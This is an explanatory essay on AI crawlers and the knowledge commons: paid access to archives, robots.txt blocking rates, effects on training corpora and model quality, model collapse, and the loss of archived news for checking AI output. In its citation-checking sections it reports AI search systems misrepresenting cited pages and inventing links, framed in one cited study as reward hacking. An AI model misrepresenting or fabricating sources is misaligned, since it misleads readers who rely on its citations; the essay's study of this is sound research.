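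The people who write, maintain and read these collections have little say in any of the paid schemes. Wikimedia publishes annual accounts for Enterprise, reviews paying customers for human-rights risks and informs its board before it signs unusually large or risky contracts. That is more oversight than most charities give their commercial activities. But volunteers can't judge whether Google pays a fair price because they don't know what it pays. With Pay Per Crawl, Cloudflare decides which crawlers it recognises and how to classify them, and the site owner chooses among the options. *terms.txt* would give each owner more control, though a library's IT department might write the file without consulting readers.

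### When the commons becomes a shop

Hess and Ostrom listed enclosure as a threat to shared knowledge, and critics fear that paid access is enclosure in a more acceptable form. EFF warns that sites able to identify every bot could shut out competitors and dissidents, among others. Techdirt worries that if site owners get used to charging any program that fetches a page, people with poor sight who use tools that read web pages aloud may have to pay for access that sighted readers get free.

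Paid access also favours rich AI companies. Google can easily afford a live feed of Wikipedia, while a graduate student has to make do with a monthly snapshot. If many sites charge, companies that already have a good dataset gain a further advantage over those that must pay to assemble one. Noroozian and colleagues expect this kind of closure to concentrate power over AI in a few hands.

Some evidence suggests that selling access leads publishers to see free copies as leaks. Fines Schlumberger (2026), in *L'enclosure des communs numériques sous la pression de l'IA*, reports that more than 340 American news sites have blocked the Internet Archive's crawlers, mostly for fear that AI companies would train on its copies without paying. None of the publishers has produced evidence that a company did so. The *New York Times* was blocking one of the Archive's crawlers in 2021, before ChatGPT existed,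 so AI can't explain all of the blocking.

Wikimedia's best reply is that nobody has to pay to read, copy or reuse Wikipedia. It gives the Internet Archive the full paid service for free, and its announced customers include small firms such as Ecosia, a search engine, and Pleias, which trains open models. *terms.txt* argues instead that sites are already closing themselves off in crude ways, and that an owner who can charge commercial crawlers and admit researchers has less reason to block both. This argument is persuasive only if owners do admit researchers, and those short of money may be tempted not to.

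Khattar and Kostakis are among the sharpest critics of Wikimedia's deals, but they call a charge for heavy commercial use a "minimal condition for reciprocity". In their view, charging becomes enclosure when the terms are secret, a few customers supply the money and the community has no real say. Those conditions seem a better test than whether anyone pays. A library that charged for fast delivery of 100,000 scans, but let everyone download them slowly for free, would still be running a commons.

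Once a library depended on income from paid access, it would be tempted to let its free service get worse to sell more subscriptions. The Wikimedia Foundation limits Wikimedia Enterprise to 30% of its total revenue. At present levels that would be about $62 million, more than seven times what Enterprise earns now. Khattar and Kostakis would also limit how much of the budget any single client or industry can supply. The present cap would allow one company to provide the entire 30%, and the foundation would then find it very hard to throttle that company's crawlers.

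### Levies and collective bargaining

A levy on high-volume AI use of the commons would avoid negotiating with thousands of archives. Khattar and Kostakis propose one, along with long-term contracts and steadier public and philanthropic funding. They want Wikimedia's AI income to support smaller language editions, community governance and contributors. They doubt that occasional grants would be enough. OpenSSL, the free security software on which much of the internet relied, was receiving about $2,000 a year in donations when researchers found the serious Heartbleed flaw in 2014. Emergency funding followed, but only briefly.

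A levy on use has the same problem as a charge per crawl, because someone has to count the use, and the operators of disguised crawlers don't report theirs. A levy on AI companies' sales wouldn't need a count. Many European countries already add a similar small charge to the price of blank discs or recording devices to compensate authors for private copying, and even buyers who never copy anything pay it. A sales levy would also apply to a company that buys its training data from an anonymous scraper, if it sells its products in the country that imposes the levy.

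Supporting a thousand archives in the position of the one with two million requests would take $18 million a year, less than the Internet Archive's annual income of about $27 million. Dividing the money would be the hard part. If archives were paid according to their traffic, they would have a reason to overcount bots or even attract them. If they were paid according to their costs, somebody would have to audit a thousand server bills and decide how much of each was due to AI. A fund that instead paid for shared services, such as hosting and defences that any archive could use, would avoid most of that paperwork.

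Archives could also bargain together without waiting for a law. Library consortia already negotiate with publishers on behalf of many members, and a shared hub of the kind that OpenAIRE's working group is considering could do the same with AI companies. A company would then need only one contract and one piece of software, rather than separate ones for each archive, which would remove its best excuse for crawling. The hub would have to stay open to small users and be enough of an improvement on crawling that companies would choose it. Otherwise, the archives would be paying for the hub as well as for crawler traffic.

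## Does blocking crawlers make AI training data worse?

When one archive closes its site, an AI company loses almost nothing, as Masnick said of his own articles. The loss could add up, though, if the best sites closed and the worst stayed open. Some researchers worry that this will spoil the text that future models learn from. The argument has four steps:

1. Good sources restrict crawlers more than poor ones do.
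2. Crawlers obey the restrictions.
3. Developers can't get the same text anywhere else.
4. New training corpora (collections of text for training models) therefore lean towards poor sources.

Even if all four are true, it takes further evidence to show that the models themselves get worse.

### What blocking could do to a corpus

Suppose a corpus has 80 units of reputable text and 20 units of poor text, and site owners block crawlers from 60% of the reputable text and 10% of the poor text. If every crawler complies, 32 units of reputable text and 18 units of poor text remain, so the poor share rises from 20% to 36%. If crawlers comply only half the time, it rises to about 25%.

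| What happens | Reputable units | Poor units | Poor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No blocking | 80 | 20 | 20% |
| Full compliance | 32 | 18 | 36% |
| Half of requests comply | 56 | 19 | 25% |
| Full compliance, but open sites carry copies of half the blocked reputable text | 56 | 18 | 24% |
| Full compliance, and the developer filters out half of the poor text | 32 | 9 | 22% |

A developer who could recognise poor text perfectly would do better still. Throwing out 10 of the 18 poor units would restore the original mixture, though the corpus would be 60% smaller than the original. Blocking would then have reduced the amount of text but not its quality, and that loss matters much less to a company with text to spare.

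The 60% is realistic for reputable news sites but far too high for most of the web.

### How much text site owners have restricted

Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024), in *Consent in Crisis*, made the first large measurement of how websites' rules for crawlers have changed. They selected the 2,000 web domains that supplied the most text to each of three open corpora built from Common Crawl (C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma), and drew another 10,000 at random from the 10 million domains that all three share. They then tracked each site's rules month by month from January 2016 to April 2024, using the Internet Archive's old copies of robots.txt files.

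They measured text in tokens, the words and word fragments that models read. A token counted as restricted if its domain completely barred at least one crawler run by any of seven organisations, including OpenAI, Google, Common Crawl and the Internet Archive. Site owners had restricted about 1% of the tokens in the three corpora in mid-2023 and 5% to 7% by April 2024. In the domains that supplied the most text, the share rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33% in a year. For the news sites among them, it rose from 3% to nearly 45%.

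These figures overstate what any one developer stood to lose, because a site that refused only OpenAI counted the same as one that refused every developer. Among C4's largest domains, owners barred OpenAI from 25.9% of tokens, Common Crawl from 13.3% and Meta from 4.1%. The restricted text was still in the corpora, which anyone could download. A developer would lose it only by rebuilding the corpora and following the new rules.

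Longpre and colleagues forecast that website owners would restrict another 2% to 4% of tokens by April 2025, which seems to have been about right. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) applied the robots.txt rules of January 2025 to FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational web text, which removed 8% of its tokens.

*Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) found that over 20% of the FineWeb-Edu tokens it sampled from before 2024 came from sites that had barred Common Crawl from those same pages by August 2025. This looks much worse than the earlier figure, but the sample covered only the million most visited sites, and more popular sites are more likely to block crawlers. In September 2025, 10.6% of those million sites barred GPTBot from the whole site, compared with 25.2% of the top thousand.

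Most ordinary sites do not restrict crawlers. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, crawled 3.4 million sites in five European countries in October 2026. The share that had opted out of AI training ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* found that 18 of 569 startups' sites (3.2%) blocked at least one training crawler.

Lawenda also found that such counts are too low. He took his lists of sites from Common Crawl, which rarely records a site that blocks its crawler. When he drew a random sample from Slovakia's official register of domains instead, the opt-out rate rose from 2.94% to 4.30%. His method also misses blocks by protection services, which don't appear in robots.txt. Many libraries rely on those services, so the published figures are a poor measure of how much library text crawlers can still reach.

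### Reputable sites and misinformation sites

The best evidence that reputable sites restrict AI crawlers more comes from *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2026). The study used ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, which judges the accuracy of news outlets, to classify 3,369 sites as reputable and 710 as spreading misinformation. Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable ones barred at least one AI crawler completely, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites.

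About 58% of all working reputable sites bar an AI crawler, compared with 7% of misinformation sites. This gap is a little wider than the one among sites with a robots.txt file, because fewer misinformation sites have the file. The gap has also grown since September 2023, when, among sites with the file, 23% of reputable sites and 4.6% of misinformation sites barred an AI crawler.

Sites can also refuse crawlers without using robots.txt. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues requested each site's home page under the name ClaudeBot, and 24.8% of reputable sites and 25.6% of misinformation sites rejected the request. Some of these sites may have detected that the request didn't come from Anthropic and would have admitted the real ClaudeBot. Even so, misinformation sites may be harder to crawl than their robots.txt files suggest.

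Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found a similar gap, with 55.4% of outlets rated high for factual reporting blocking GPTBot, compared with 3.7% of those rated low. Both studies used the same organisation's ratings, so any faults in those ratings affect both. But a gap this large would probably remain even with considerable disagreement about individual outlets.

Outside news, blocking is a weaker sign of quality. Shoptet, a company that runs online shops in Central Europe, opts its customers out of AI training by default in their robots.txt files. Lawenda attributes 78% of Czech opt-outs to one such default template. Without it, the Czech opt-out rate would fall from 3.82% to 0.84%. Losing the product pages of thousands of small shops may well improve a training corpus.

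### Do developers have other copies?

The best-known training crawlers mostly obey robots.txt, and so does Common Crawl's, so a ban should keep most of a site's new pages out of the open corpora, though their text may still get in by other routes.

News articles can remain in training data after their publisher opts out, because other sites republish them. Fan and colleagues measured how many documents in the FineWeb-Edu dataset contained a 50-token passage that also appeared on the *New York Times* site. The share was 0.354% in the full dataset and 0.267% after they removed every site that had opted out. When they checked by hand, many of the matches were republished articles.

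A scanned letter in a county archive, however, may have no other copy online. The argument that developers have no alternative is therefore strongest for the obscure material that libraries and archives hold.

Developers can also get around a ban by using old copies. Blocking Common Crawl today doesn't remove a site's pages from the 2019 crawls, and most developers who use those crawls keep those pages. But old copies don't contain new facts, and Longpre and colleagues warned that restrictions would bias training data towards older content. A company can also pay for access. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti list the *Wall Street Journal*, the *Washington Post* and *Le Monde* among the outlets that admit OpenAI's crawlers while refusing others, and link this pattern to licensing deals.

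### Have the corpora changed?

FineWeb, the larger corpus from which FineWeb-Edu comes, gets new material from each Common Crawl release, so researchers can compare years. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the share of its tokens from outlets rated high for factual reporting fell from 0.46% in 2020 to 0.26% in 2025. The share of text from strongly partisan sites rose from 27.7% to 31.0%. Critics of blocking would expect changes in this direction.

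Sites began to bar AI crawlers in large numbers only in 2023, and a comparison of 2020 with 2025 can't separate the effect of blocking from other changes in those five years. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti don't claim that blocking was the cause. Their figures for partisan text are also hard to reconcile with another passage in the same paper, which reports increases of 43.5% on the right and 54.6% on the left between the periods before and after 2023.

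In *Infini-News*, Lazzaroni, Lasser and Solovev (2026) counted 1.36 billion articles in Common Crawl's separate news archive and found that the monthly number there also dropped after peaking at 18.1 million in November 2022. They suggest that publishers' bans may be connected to the drop. But the archive finds articles through the feeds that publishers provide for news readers, so the number would also drop if publishers stopped maintaining their feeds.

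Educational quality, by contrast, seems to have risen. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti scored samples of FineWeb with the model that FineWeb's makers had used to pick out educational text. The share that passed rose from an average of 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% afterwards. A fluent AI-generated explainer might also pass, so this is weaker evidence of good sources than it looks.

Developers can filter the pages they have for quality, but Paris et al. (2026), in *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*, point out that no filter can recover a page the crawler never fetched. Filtering works well when good text is plentiful and mixed with bad, but it can't replace the only website that describes a particular village's dialect if that site blocks crawlers.

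### Are the models any worse?

Fan and colleagues ran the most direct test. They trained two small models, one on the full FineWeb-Edu corpus and the other on a version without opted-out sites. Each model had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and was trained on 100 billion tokens. On ten general tests, the model trained on the full corpus averaged 42.5% and the other averaged 42.8%.

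The compliant model leads because of one test, which involves working out what a pronoun refers to. It scored 57.5% on that test, against 52.2% for the other model. Without the test, the other model leads by 41.4% to 41.1%. Either way, the overall difference is too small to mean much. When Fan and colleagues also excluded 1,158 news publishers, which removed about another 4% of the tokens, the average score was 42.6%.

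Fan and colleagues did find that the compliant model was weaker in narrower areas. It was worse at facts that usually appear in tables and lists, and at questions written to mislead a model. The clearest result was in medicine. They took a compliant model already trained on 1.6 trillion tokens and trained it on 100 billion more, with or without medical sites that had opted out. Including those sites raised the score on a test of biomedical research questions from 61.4% to 63.0%, and on a test of public health and science claims from 44.5% to 46.9%. After much less training, the medical sites made no difference to the biomedical score.

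The *New York Times* experiment had a less clear result. On 1,000 multiple-choice questions about facts in the newspaper's articles, the model trained on everything scored 28.9% and the compliant one 27.5%, a difference of 14 questions that could easily be chance.

This is a good experiment, but it can't settle the question for the largest models. Much larger models retain more rare facts, so they may lose more when sites opt out. Both of the original models were also trained on the same amount of text, from a corpus of trillions of tokens, so the test shows the effect of changing the mixture, not of running short of text. The opt-outs date from January 2025, and more sites have blocked crawlers since.

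The effect on rare facts is particularly hard to measure. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) revises an earlier test of short factual questions, some of them about niche subjects that only a few websites cover. It dropped every question whose source site used robots.txt controls on AI from Google, OpenAI or Anthropic. This step alone cut the test from 2,664 questions to 1,855, a loss of 30.4%. The decision was considerate, but it means a model that had lost those facts through blocking would get the same score as one that hadn't.

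No published study seems to have shown that a released model became worse because websites blocked crawlers. Fan and colleagues come closest. They removed opted-out text from the training data of very small models and found small losses in a few subjects. Nobody appears to have tested the effect of blocks by libraries and archives separately.

Models also kept improving from 2023 to 2026, while restrictions spread, so blocking has not crippled AI development. But they might have improved more with the missing text, since developers were also using more computing power, better methods and licensed data, which could have hidden the effect of blocking.

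### The rule-followers pay first

If blocking harms AI models, it probably harms those built by universities and non-profits first. They often depend on Common Crawl because they can't afford to crawl the web themselves, and site owners block it about as readily as they block AI companies. Among the large domains that Longpre and colleagues studied, 83.4% of those that barred any of the organisations in the study barred Common Crawl, and 32.3% barred the Internet Archive. Researchers in many fields also use Common Crawl for work unrelated to AI, and Longpre and colleagues report that over 10,000 research articles cite it.

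The developers of Apertus, an open Swiss model, went further than the rules require. They checked which sites now bar AI crawlers and removed those sites' pages from all the old crawls, including crawls that had been allowed at the time (*Apertus*, 2025). English lost more text than other languages did. A competitor who kept the old copies would have a larger corpus and, if the medical results of Fan and colleagues hold for bigger models, probably a model with slightly more knowledge.

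Large companies can partly make up for the lost data by buying licences, though the prices are mostly secret, and by using copies they made before the bans. However, site owners are more likely to know their crawlers' names and block them. Among owners in Longpre and colleagues' sample who barred at least one organisation, 91.5% barred OpenAI, but only 52.3% barred Cohere, a smaller developer. A newcomer that runs its own crawler may therefore be able to reach sites that OpenAI can't, at least until owners hear of it, but one that relies on Common Crawl doesn't have this advantage.

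### When models train on AI output

AI-generated text is making older collections more interesting to developers. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) analysed 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl. They estimated that 24% of the pages Common Crawl could reach in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited, up from almost none before 2022. They corrected for detection programs missing some AI text and wrongly flagging some human writing.

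The share of AI text was 29.5% on .com sites but about 6% on the sites of American universities and government bodies. It was 11.6% on the sites that other important sites link to most, including Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, and 27.5% on the least connected sites. If the best-known sites are both the most likely to block crawlers and the least likely to contain AI text, blocking should raise the proportion of AI text in new corpora. It may already have done so in this sample, since Common Crawl doesn't fetch pages that block it.

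The worry about AI text goes back to 2024, when Shumailov and colleagues showed that models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models can degenerate, an effect called model collapse. *RAG Collapse* (2026) explains it with a die. Ten rolls of a fair die will include no 2 about one time in six. A new die made to match those ten rolls can never roll a 2, and neither can any die copied from it. Language models lose rare words and unusual facts in much the same way, because a sample of one model's output leaves some of them out and the next model learns from that sample.

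Real data can bring the missing 2 back if the person making each new die also looks at rolls of the original. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) summarises two 2024 replies, by Gerstgrasser and colleagues and Kazdan and colleagues, which found that keeping enough human-written data in the mixture prevents or weakens collapse. The most alarming experiments involve throwing away the human text each time a model is trained, which developers don't normally do.

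Later work supports that picture. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) concludes that collapse is inevitable for models that train only on synthetic data, and that an adequate share of real data is critical for stability. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) calculates that developers need more human data than earlier research implied, and notes that adding a small fixed proportion doesn't seem to be enough. Developers also clean their data, watermark AI output to recognise it later, and filter what their models produce. *Language Generation with Replay* (Racca, Valko and Sanyal, 2026) shows mathematically that such measures can work in some circumstances and fail in others.

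Besides blocking, chatbot use could reduce the supply of new human writing that crawlers can collect. Noroozian and colleagues cite a study that found activity on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, fell by 25% within six months of ChatGPT's release, relative to similar sites in Russia and China, where ChatGPT wasn't readily available.

### What libraries can supply

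A library can often prove how old a text is. A developer doesn't need an unreliable detector to know that a newspaper printed in 1890 contains no AI output. Web text from before 2022 has nearly the same advantage, but Common Crawl and others copied much of it long ago. The collections that could gain the most value are those that nobody has scanned yet, or that sit on sites crawlers have never fully copied.

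Harvard's release of almost a million out-of-copyright books suggests how much text a library could contribute. If the average book has 100,000 words, the collection holds nearly 100 billion words, about as much text as each of Fan and colleagues' small models processed in its first training run. That is a lot for one library but very little compared with the trillions of words in the large web corpora. The collection's value to a developer would come from its long, edited texts and its material on subjects that the web covers badly.

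Scanning software misreads worn type in old books, and their authors held the views and knew only the science of their time. A model that learned medicine mainly from out-of-copyright books would be dangerous. These books can balance a corpus that is filling up with AI text, but they can't replace the current journals and newspapers that have opted out.

A library can block crawlers without reducing the data available for AI training if it releases the same collection as a bulk file. Developers get cleaner text than they would by crawling, and small developers get it on the same terms as large ones. Training data is lost when libraries block crawlers but don't have the staff or money to prepare a bulk file.

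## Does blocking crawlers weaken the record used to check AI output?

The old texts with known dates that can help train a model are also useful for checking its output. Someone who doubts a chatbot's account of a flood in 1911 can look up a newspaper from that week. Blocking crawlers might hinder such checks by stopping the programs people use to check citations, or by keeping web archives from saving pages before they change or disappear.

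### What a check requires

To check a claim against a source, a person needs access to the original or a faithful copy. The original needs a date, because a report from 1911 is better evidence about the flood than a 2026 web page that may have copied the chatbot. It also needs a known author or holder, so the person can judge how far to trust it. There should be some sign that nobody has altered it, such as an identical copy elsewhere. The provenance base is the stock of accessible, dated and attributable originals that people can trace claims to.

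An AI answer can link to a working page and still misrepresent it, and a reader can discover this only by opening the page. *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) put 11,200 questions from Stack Exchange, a family of question-and-answer sites, to ten AI systems that search the web, then compared the answers with the pages they cited. An AI judge, which agreed well with human raters on a sample, found that 30.6% of the 761,495 citations it could assess distorted the cited page. In most of these cases, the page didn't support the claim at all.

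### One newspaper page

Suppose a chatbot says a town's bridge opened on June 3, 1911, and cites a scanned newspaper page on a county library's website. A reader who follows the link can see the paper's name and date at the top, find the article, and judge whether it supports the claim. The reader also knows which library holds the scan and, if something looks wrong with it, can ask whether another library has the same issue on paper or microfilm.

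A checking program does much the same thing faster. It fetches the page and has a language model compare the claim with the text that software extracted from the scan. The check can fail at several points.

| Problem | A human reader | A checking program |
|---|---|---|
| The library's site is down | Tries again tomorrow or telephones the library | May record a dead link and move on |
| The library blocks the reader's country | Can't see the page without a VPN | Gets in if it runs on a server somewhere else |
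| The page requires a log-in | Can register, if the library accepts outsiders | Usually stops there |
| The page's address has changed, and no web archive saved the old one | Can search for the newspaper by title and date | May decide that the chatbot invented the source |

An AI judge's verdict on a citation can depend as much on whether a library blocks the judge as on the citation itself. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) used an AI judge to decide whether citations were real. When it checked medical citations, the judge often ran into paywalls and answered "unverifiable". That answer also covers citations that the available evidence can't settle, and a user in a hurry may read either kind as "fake". The judge sometimes didn't mention that it had been blocked, so the study could give only a minimum for how often this happened.

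A program may be able to open a page but not use it. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) tested how well AI tools could find articles on a subject in meteorology. The publisher Wiley provides articles from before about 2005 in the magazine *Weather* only as scanned images, so a phrase search couldn't match their text. One tool also found none of 11 articles until it had a log-in, because a scientific society's website refused its automated requests. The study concludes that access, rather than the tools' ability, limited what they found.

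### How far the checkers get

Seo and colleagues' own crawler, which obeyed robots.txt, retrieved 58.3% of the 396,670 different addresses that the AI systems had cited. Some of the rest were probably dead or broken, but the failures were concentrated on forums and question-and-answer sites that block bots. A crawler that obeys robots.txt can therefore miss a large part of what chatbots cite, though that part is mostly discussion threads rather than archives.

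Pages cited by AI aren't necessarily harder to open than other pages. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of medical searches on Google, reports that 11.7% of the pages cited in Google's AI summaries could not be read, compared with 14.0% of the ordinary results.

The best evidence that blocks cause failed checks comes from *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026). The study covered 168,021 web addresses that three AI models had cited in answer to expert questions. Depending on the model, 6.6% to 17.0% of the addresses returned the error message that sites use to refuse a visitor, mostly from academic publishers' sites. An audit with a full browser found that 99.7% of the refusals came from live pages.

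A person with an ordinary browser could presumably have reached nearly all those pages, or at least their paywalls. The blocks stopped a simple checking program, and they stop graduate students' scripts in much the same way. A checker that runs a real browser can get through, but it costs more per page. Masnick, who gives links to an AI tool when he checks his own articles, writes in Techdirt's *News Publishers Are Now Blocking The Internet Archive* that the tool increasingly reports that it can't open them.

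Checking scholarly references poses a related difficulty because it depends on large indexes. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026), an audit of references in survey papers about AI, could not use one important index because it blocked automated queries. Theses and technical reports were often missing from the others, so a person had to judge those references by hand. About one reference in a thousand turned out to be fabricated, and the study withdrew an earlier forecast that such errors would build up from one survey to the next. Repositories hold many such theses and reports, and a repository that accidentally blocks an index makes its own papers more likely to be mistaken for fabrications.

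These studies show that automated checks are incomplete and that blocking is one reason. None of them compares the same citations before and after a site began blocking, so they don't measure how much worse checking has become.

### Invented, or only lost?

When a cited link is dead, a checker has to work out whether the page ever existed, usually by searching the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's collection of more than a trillion saved web pages. If the Archive has a copy, the page was real. If not, Rao and colleagues count the link as invented. By this test, 3% to 13% of the links cited by ten AI models and research agents from 2025 were invented. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) uses a similar test but describes such links as "likely, rather than definitively" invented.

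The caution is sensible, since a real page that the Archive never saved will also fail the test. The Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2026) gives an idea of how often that might happen. It checked the Wayback Machine for 5.4 million pages sampled by the Pew Research Center, all of which once existed. About 26% of all the pages were dead, made up of 16% with an archived copy and 10% without. The test would therefore have wrongly classed about 38% of the dead pages as invented.

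This could substantially change the results for some models. Of the links cited by OpenAI's research agent, 10.1% didn't work. The Archive had copies of 6.6% and not the other 3.5%. If the Archive had missed 38% of the real pages that died, about 10.7% of the cited links would be to such pages. That is more than the 10.1% that were broken, so the agent may not have invented any. For Google's research agent, the same correction lowers the share of invented links from 13.3% to about 10%. For four OpenAI models, the Archive had no copies of any of the broken links, so invention remains the better explanation.

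The correction is rough, because the pages that AI models cite may be better known and better archived than those in Pew's sample. Rao and colleagues present their figures as minimums, mainly because they excluded pages that blocked the checker, but they acknowledge that missing captures bias the figures upward.

A site that blocks the Archive therefore makes this test less reliable. If one of its articles disappears, a chatbot that cited it correctly will appear to have made it up.

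### Why news publishers are shutting out the Archive

News publishers are the clearest case of fears about AI making the record less complete. In January 2026, Nieman Lab, a publication about journalism, examined the robots.txt files of 1,167 news websites in a database kept by the journalist Ben Welsh. According to Techdirt, it found that 241 sites in nine countries barred at least one of four crawlers it associated with the Internet Archive. Most of those sites belonged to USA Today Co., formerly called Gannett, the largest newspaper company in the United States.

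By May the count had risen to 382 sites, of which 342 were local outlets and 93% were American, according to Deck and Tameez (2026), in *More than 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive’s access*. Many of them belonged to chains such as McClatchy, Advance Local and Tribune Publishing. The rise from 241 to 382 overstates how quickly publishers were acting, because Deck and Tameez had added more crawler names to their list and searched some sites outside Welsh's database. Mark Graham, who directs the Wayback Machine, says the Archive doesn't use one of the crawlers they counted. They kept it on the list because publishers block it thinking it belongs to the Archive, though a site that blocks only that crawler doesn't keep the Archive out.

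Some publishers have gone beyond robots.txt. The *New York Times* told Nieman Lab that it was "hard blocking" the Archive's crawlers. The *Guardian* arranged with the Archive to remove its article pages from the Wayback Machine's URL search, though its homepages and topic pages remain. A search there for the *Des Moines Register* returns a message that the URL "has been excluded".

The publishers mostly say that AI companies could take their articles from the Archive without asking permission. The *Guardian* became concerned when it saw in its logs how often the Archive visited. Nicholas Thompson, who runs *The Atlantic*, called the Wayback Machine an amazing resource, but said that anything put there would go to the large AI companies and to "everybody who's building some kind of subsidiary AI". Hackaday's *News Sites Are Blocking Internet Archive Over AI Scraping Fears* (2026) reports that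 *The Baltimore Banner* feared chatbots would cite its work improperly.

*News sites are locking out the Internet Archive* (2026) argues that publishers also want to sell their back catalogues to AI companies and to stop readers from using the Archive to get round paywalls. A publisher with those aims has reason to block the Archive even without proof that anyone has scraped it, because a free copy weakens its position in negotiations.

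### Did AI companies use the back door?

No publisher has confirmed to Nieman Lab that an AI company took its articles from the Wayback Machine, and the *Guardian* said it hadn't documented any instance of this. Graham calls the fears "understandable, but unfounded" in Techdirt's *Preserving The Web Is Not The Problem. Losing It Is*. He says the Archive filters requests, limits how fast visitors can make them, and watches for new scraping patterns.

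"Unfounded" is too strong. A reader's comment beneath Graham's article quotes Nieman Lab's January report, which found that the Archive's robots.txt file blocked no crawlers, including those of the major AI companies, and included the words "please crawl our files". The Archive's terms of use allow only scholarship and research, but robots.txt doesn't mention this restriction. The same report describes an operation that scraped the Archive so heavily that the Archive blocked it twice. Those responsible later apologised, stopped and made a donation.

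This is probably the 2023 incident in which a bot tried to copy text extracted from scanned pages. If so, it shows that somebody wanted to scrape the Archive in bulk, but it has little to do with newspaper articles. The publishers are guarding against a plausible risk, but nobody has yet shown that it has happened to them.

The Archive's defences can block people as well as crawlers. In February 2026, an anonymous Techdirt commenter complained of being locked out for 15 minutes after viewing two saved articles, and indefinitely after a third. One complaint is weak evidence, but an archive that limits visitors to protect publishers faces the same choices as a library that limits them to protect its server.

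### When a second copy matters

The argument against these blocks has three premises. People who check claims need dated copies that the publisher doesn't control, blocking reduces the number of such copies, and nothing will replace them in time.

Not every check needs a copy held by somebody else. For the bridge, the library's scan is enough. An outside copy matters when the original has changed or disappeared, or when its owner is a party to the dispute. In 2018 Donald Trump complained that Google's homepage hadn't featured his State of the Union address, and Google rebutted him with the Wayback Machine's copies of the page, according to beSpacific's *Wayback Machine’s snapshots of news homepages plummet after a “breakdown”*. Screenshots from Google's own files would have been much less convincing. Fortune (2026) makes the same point about newspapers, which can archive their own stories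 but can also revise them after publication.

Publishers don't always keep everything, either. Graham recalls a senior researcher at the *New York Times* saying that the newspaper had used material from the Wayback Machine that it couldn't find in its own archives. The Internet Archive says that more than 100 news articles a month cite or rely on its saved pages. That is few compared with all the claims people check, but it probably includes many of the contested ones. *The Ephemeral Web and the Case for Proactive Archiving* (2026) says that much of this work never appears in the published story, so a count of citations would miss it.

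### Fewer captures, for another reason

The best-known figures on missing Wayback Machine captures don't support the claim that blocking caused the losses. Gizmodo's *The Wayback Machine’s Snapshotting Operations Are Undergoing a ‘Breakdown’* reports that the archive showed 1.2 million captures of 100 major news homepages between January 1 and May 15, 2025, but only 148,628 between May 17 and October 1. Daily captures per site fell 87%, from about 89 to about 11.

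Graham attributed the fall to a breakdown in some of the Archive's own projects, and said the Archive had also saved some pages that weren't yet visible because it hadn't indexed them. The fall began months before Nieman Lab reported on publishers' blocks, and the 87% figure doesn't measure the effect of fears about AI.

Not every site gets eleven captures a day, which would still be plenty. The *Kyiv Post* fell from an average of 85 a day to one, and Briefly's *The Wayback Machine's snapshots of news homepages plummet after a "breakdown"* notes that the Archive shows no copy of the newspaper's homepage from the day of a major attack in September 2025. According to The A.V. Club's *The Internet Archive has been archiving way less lately*, there is also no copy of Oregon Public Broadcasting's homepage from the day Trump ordered the National Guard to Portland. Whatever the cause of these gaps,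 historians can't use the Archive to see what those homepages showed on those days.

Nobody has published a comparable count for sites that block the Archive. The loss must be real at the *New York Times*, where the Archive's crawlers can't get in, and at the *Des Moines Register*, whose saved pages people can no longer open. Elsewhere, a robots.txt entry is evidence of what a publisher wants, but the number of lost captures is unknown. Lost captures alone wouldn't show that checking will get worse, and there seems to be no study of whether journalists or fact-checkers have made more mistakes, or given up on more claims, since the blocks began.

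### What else could hold the record

Many countries require publishers to give the national library a copy of what they publish, a rule known as legal deposit, and some have extended it to websites. In Britain, regulations from 2013 let six libraries collect British websites without asking each owner. Readers generally have to visit one of those libraries to see the pages unless the owner agrees to wider access. That is workable for a historian or a lawyer, but it rules out checking a chatbot's answer from a phone or with an automated program.

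Legal deposit also depends on where the publisher is. Most of the sites in Nieman Lab's count are American, and the United States has no general legal deposit requirement for websites, though the Library of Congress saves selected ones. National archives can also become unavailable to the public, as the UK Web Archive did for months after a cyberattack on the British Library in October 2023.

Libraries still hold printed newspapers and microfilm. These are excellent evidence about 1911, since a printed page has a date and doesn't change, but they don't include stories that appeared only online or the corrections an editor made an hour later.

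Common Crawl's news archive is another possible substitute. Lazzaroni and colleagues point out that it goes back only to August 2016, lacks articles behind paywalls, and is incomplete even for open news sites. Many publishers also began to block Common Crawl in 2023, as they revised their rules for AI crawlers. A publisher that fears AI scraping is likely to block both collections, so they tend to have the same gaps.

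Where separate copies exist, they can repair a loss. GDELT, a database that indexes news from around the world, has a gap from June 14 to July 2, 2025. *ReGKG-2025* (2026) set out to rebuild part of it with 594,348 articles from Common Crawl and the Wayback Machine, about 30% of the estimated total for the sources it selected. Each recovered record lists the archive that supplied the page and when it was saved. Having two archives helped because the gap fell during months when the Wayback Machine was also having problems.

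A digital signature lets readers check whether a copy of an article has been altered. The publisher uses a secret key to compute a short code from the article, and anyone can use the matching public key to confirm that a copy is exactly what the publisher signed. With signatures, a reader could trust a copy from almost any source. But someone must still have kept the copy, and a publisher that rewrites a story can sign the new version too. To show when a version existed, an outside party has to record the time.

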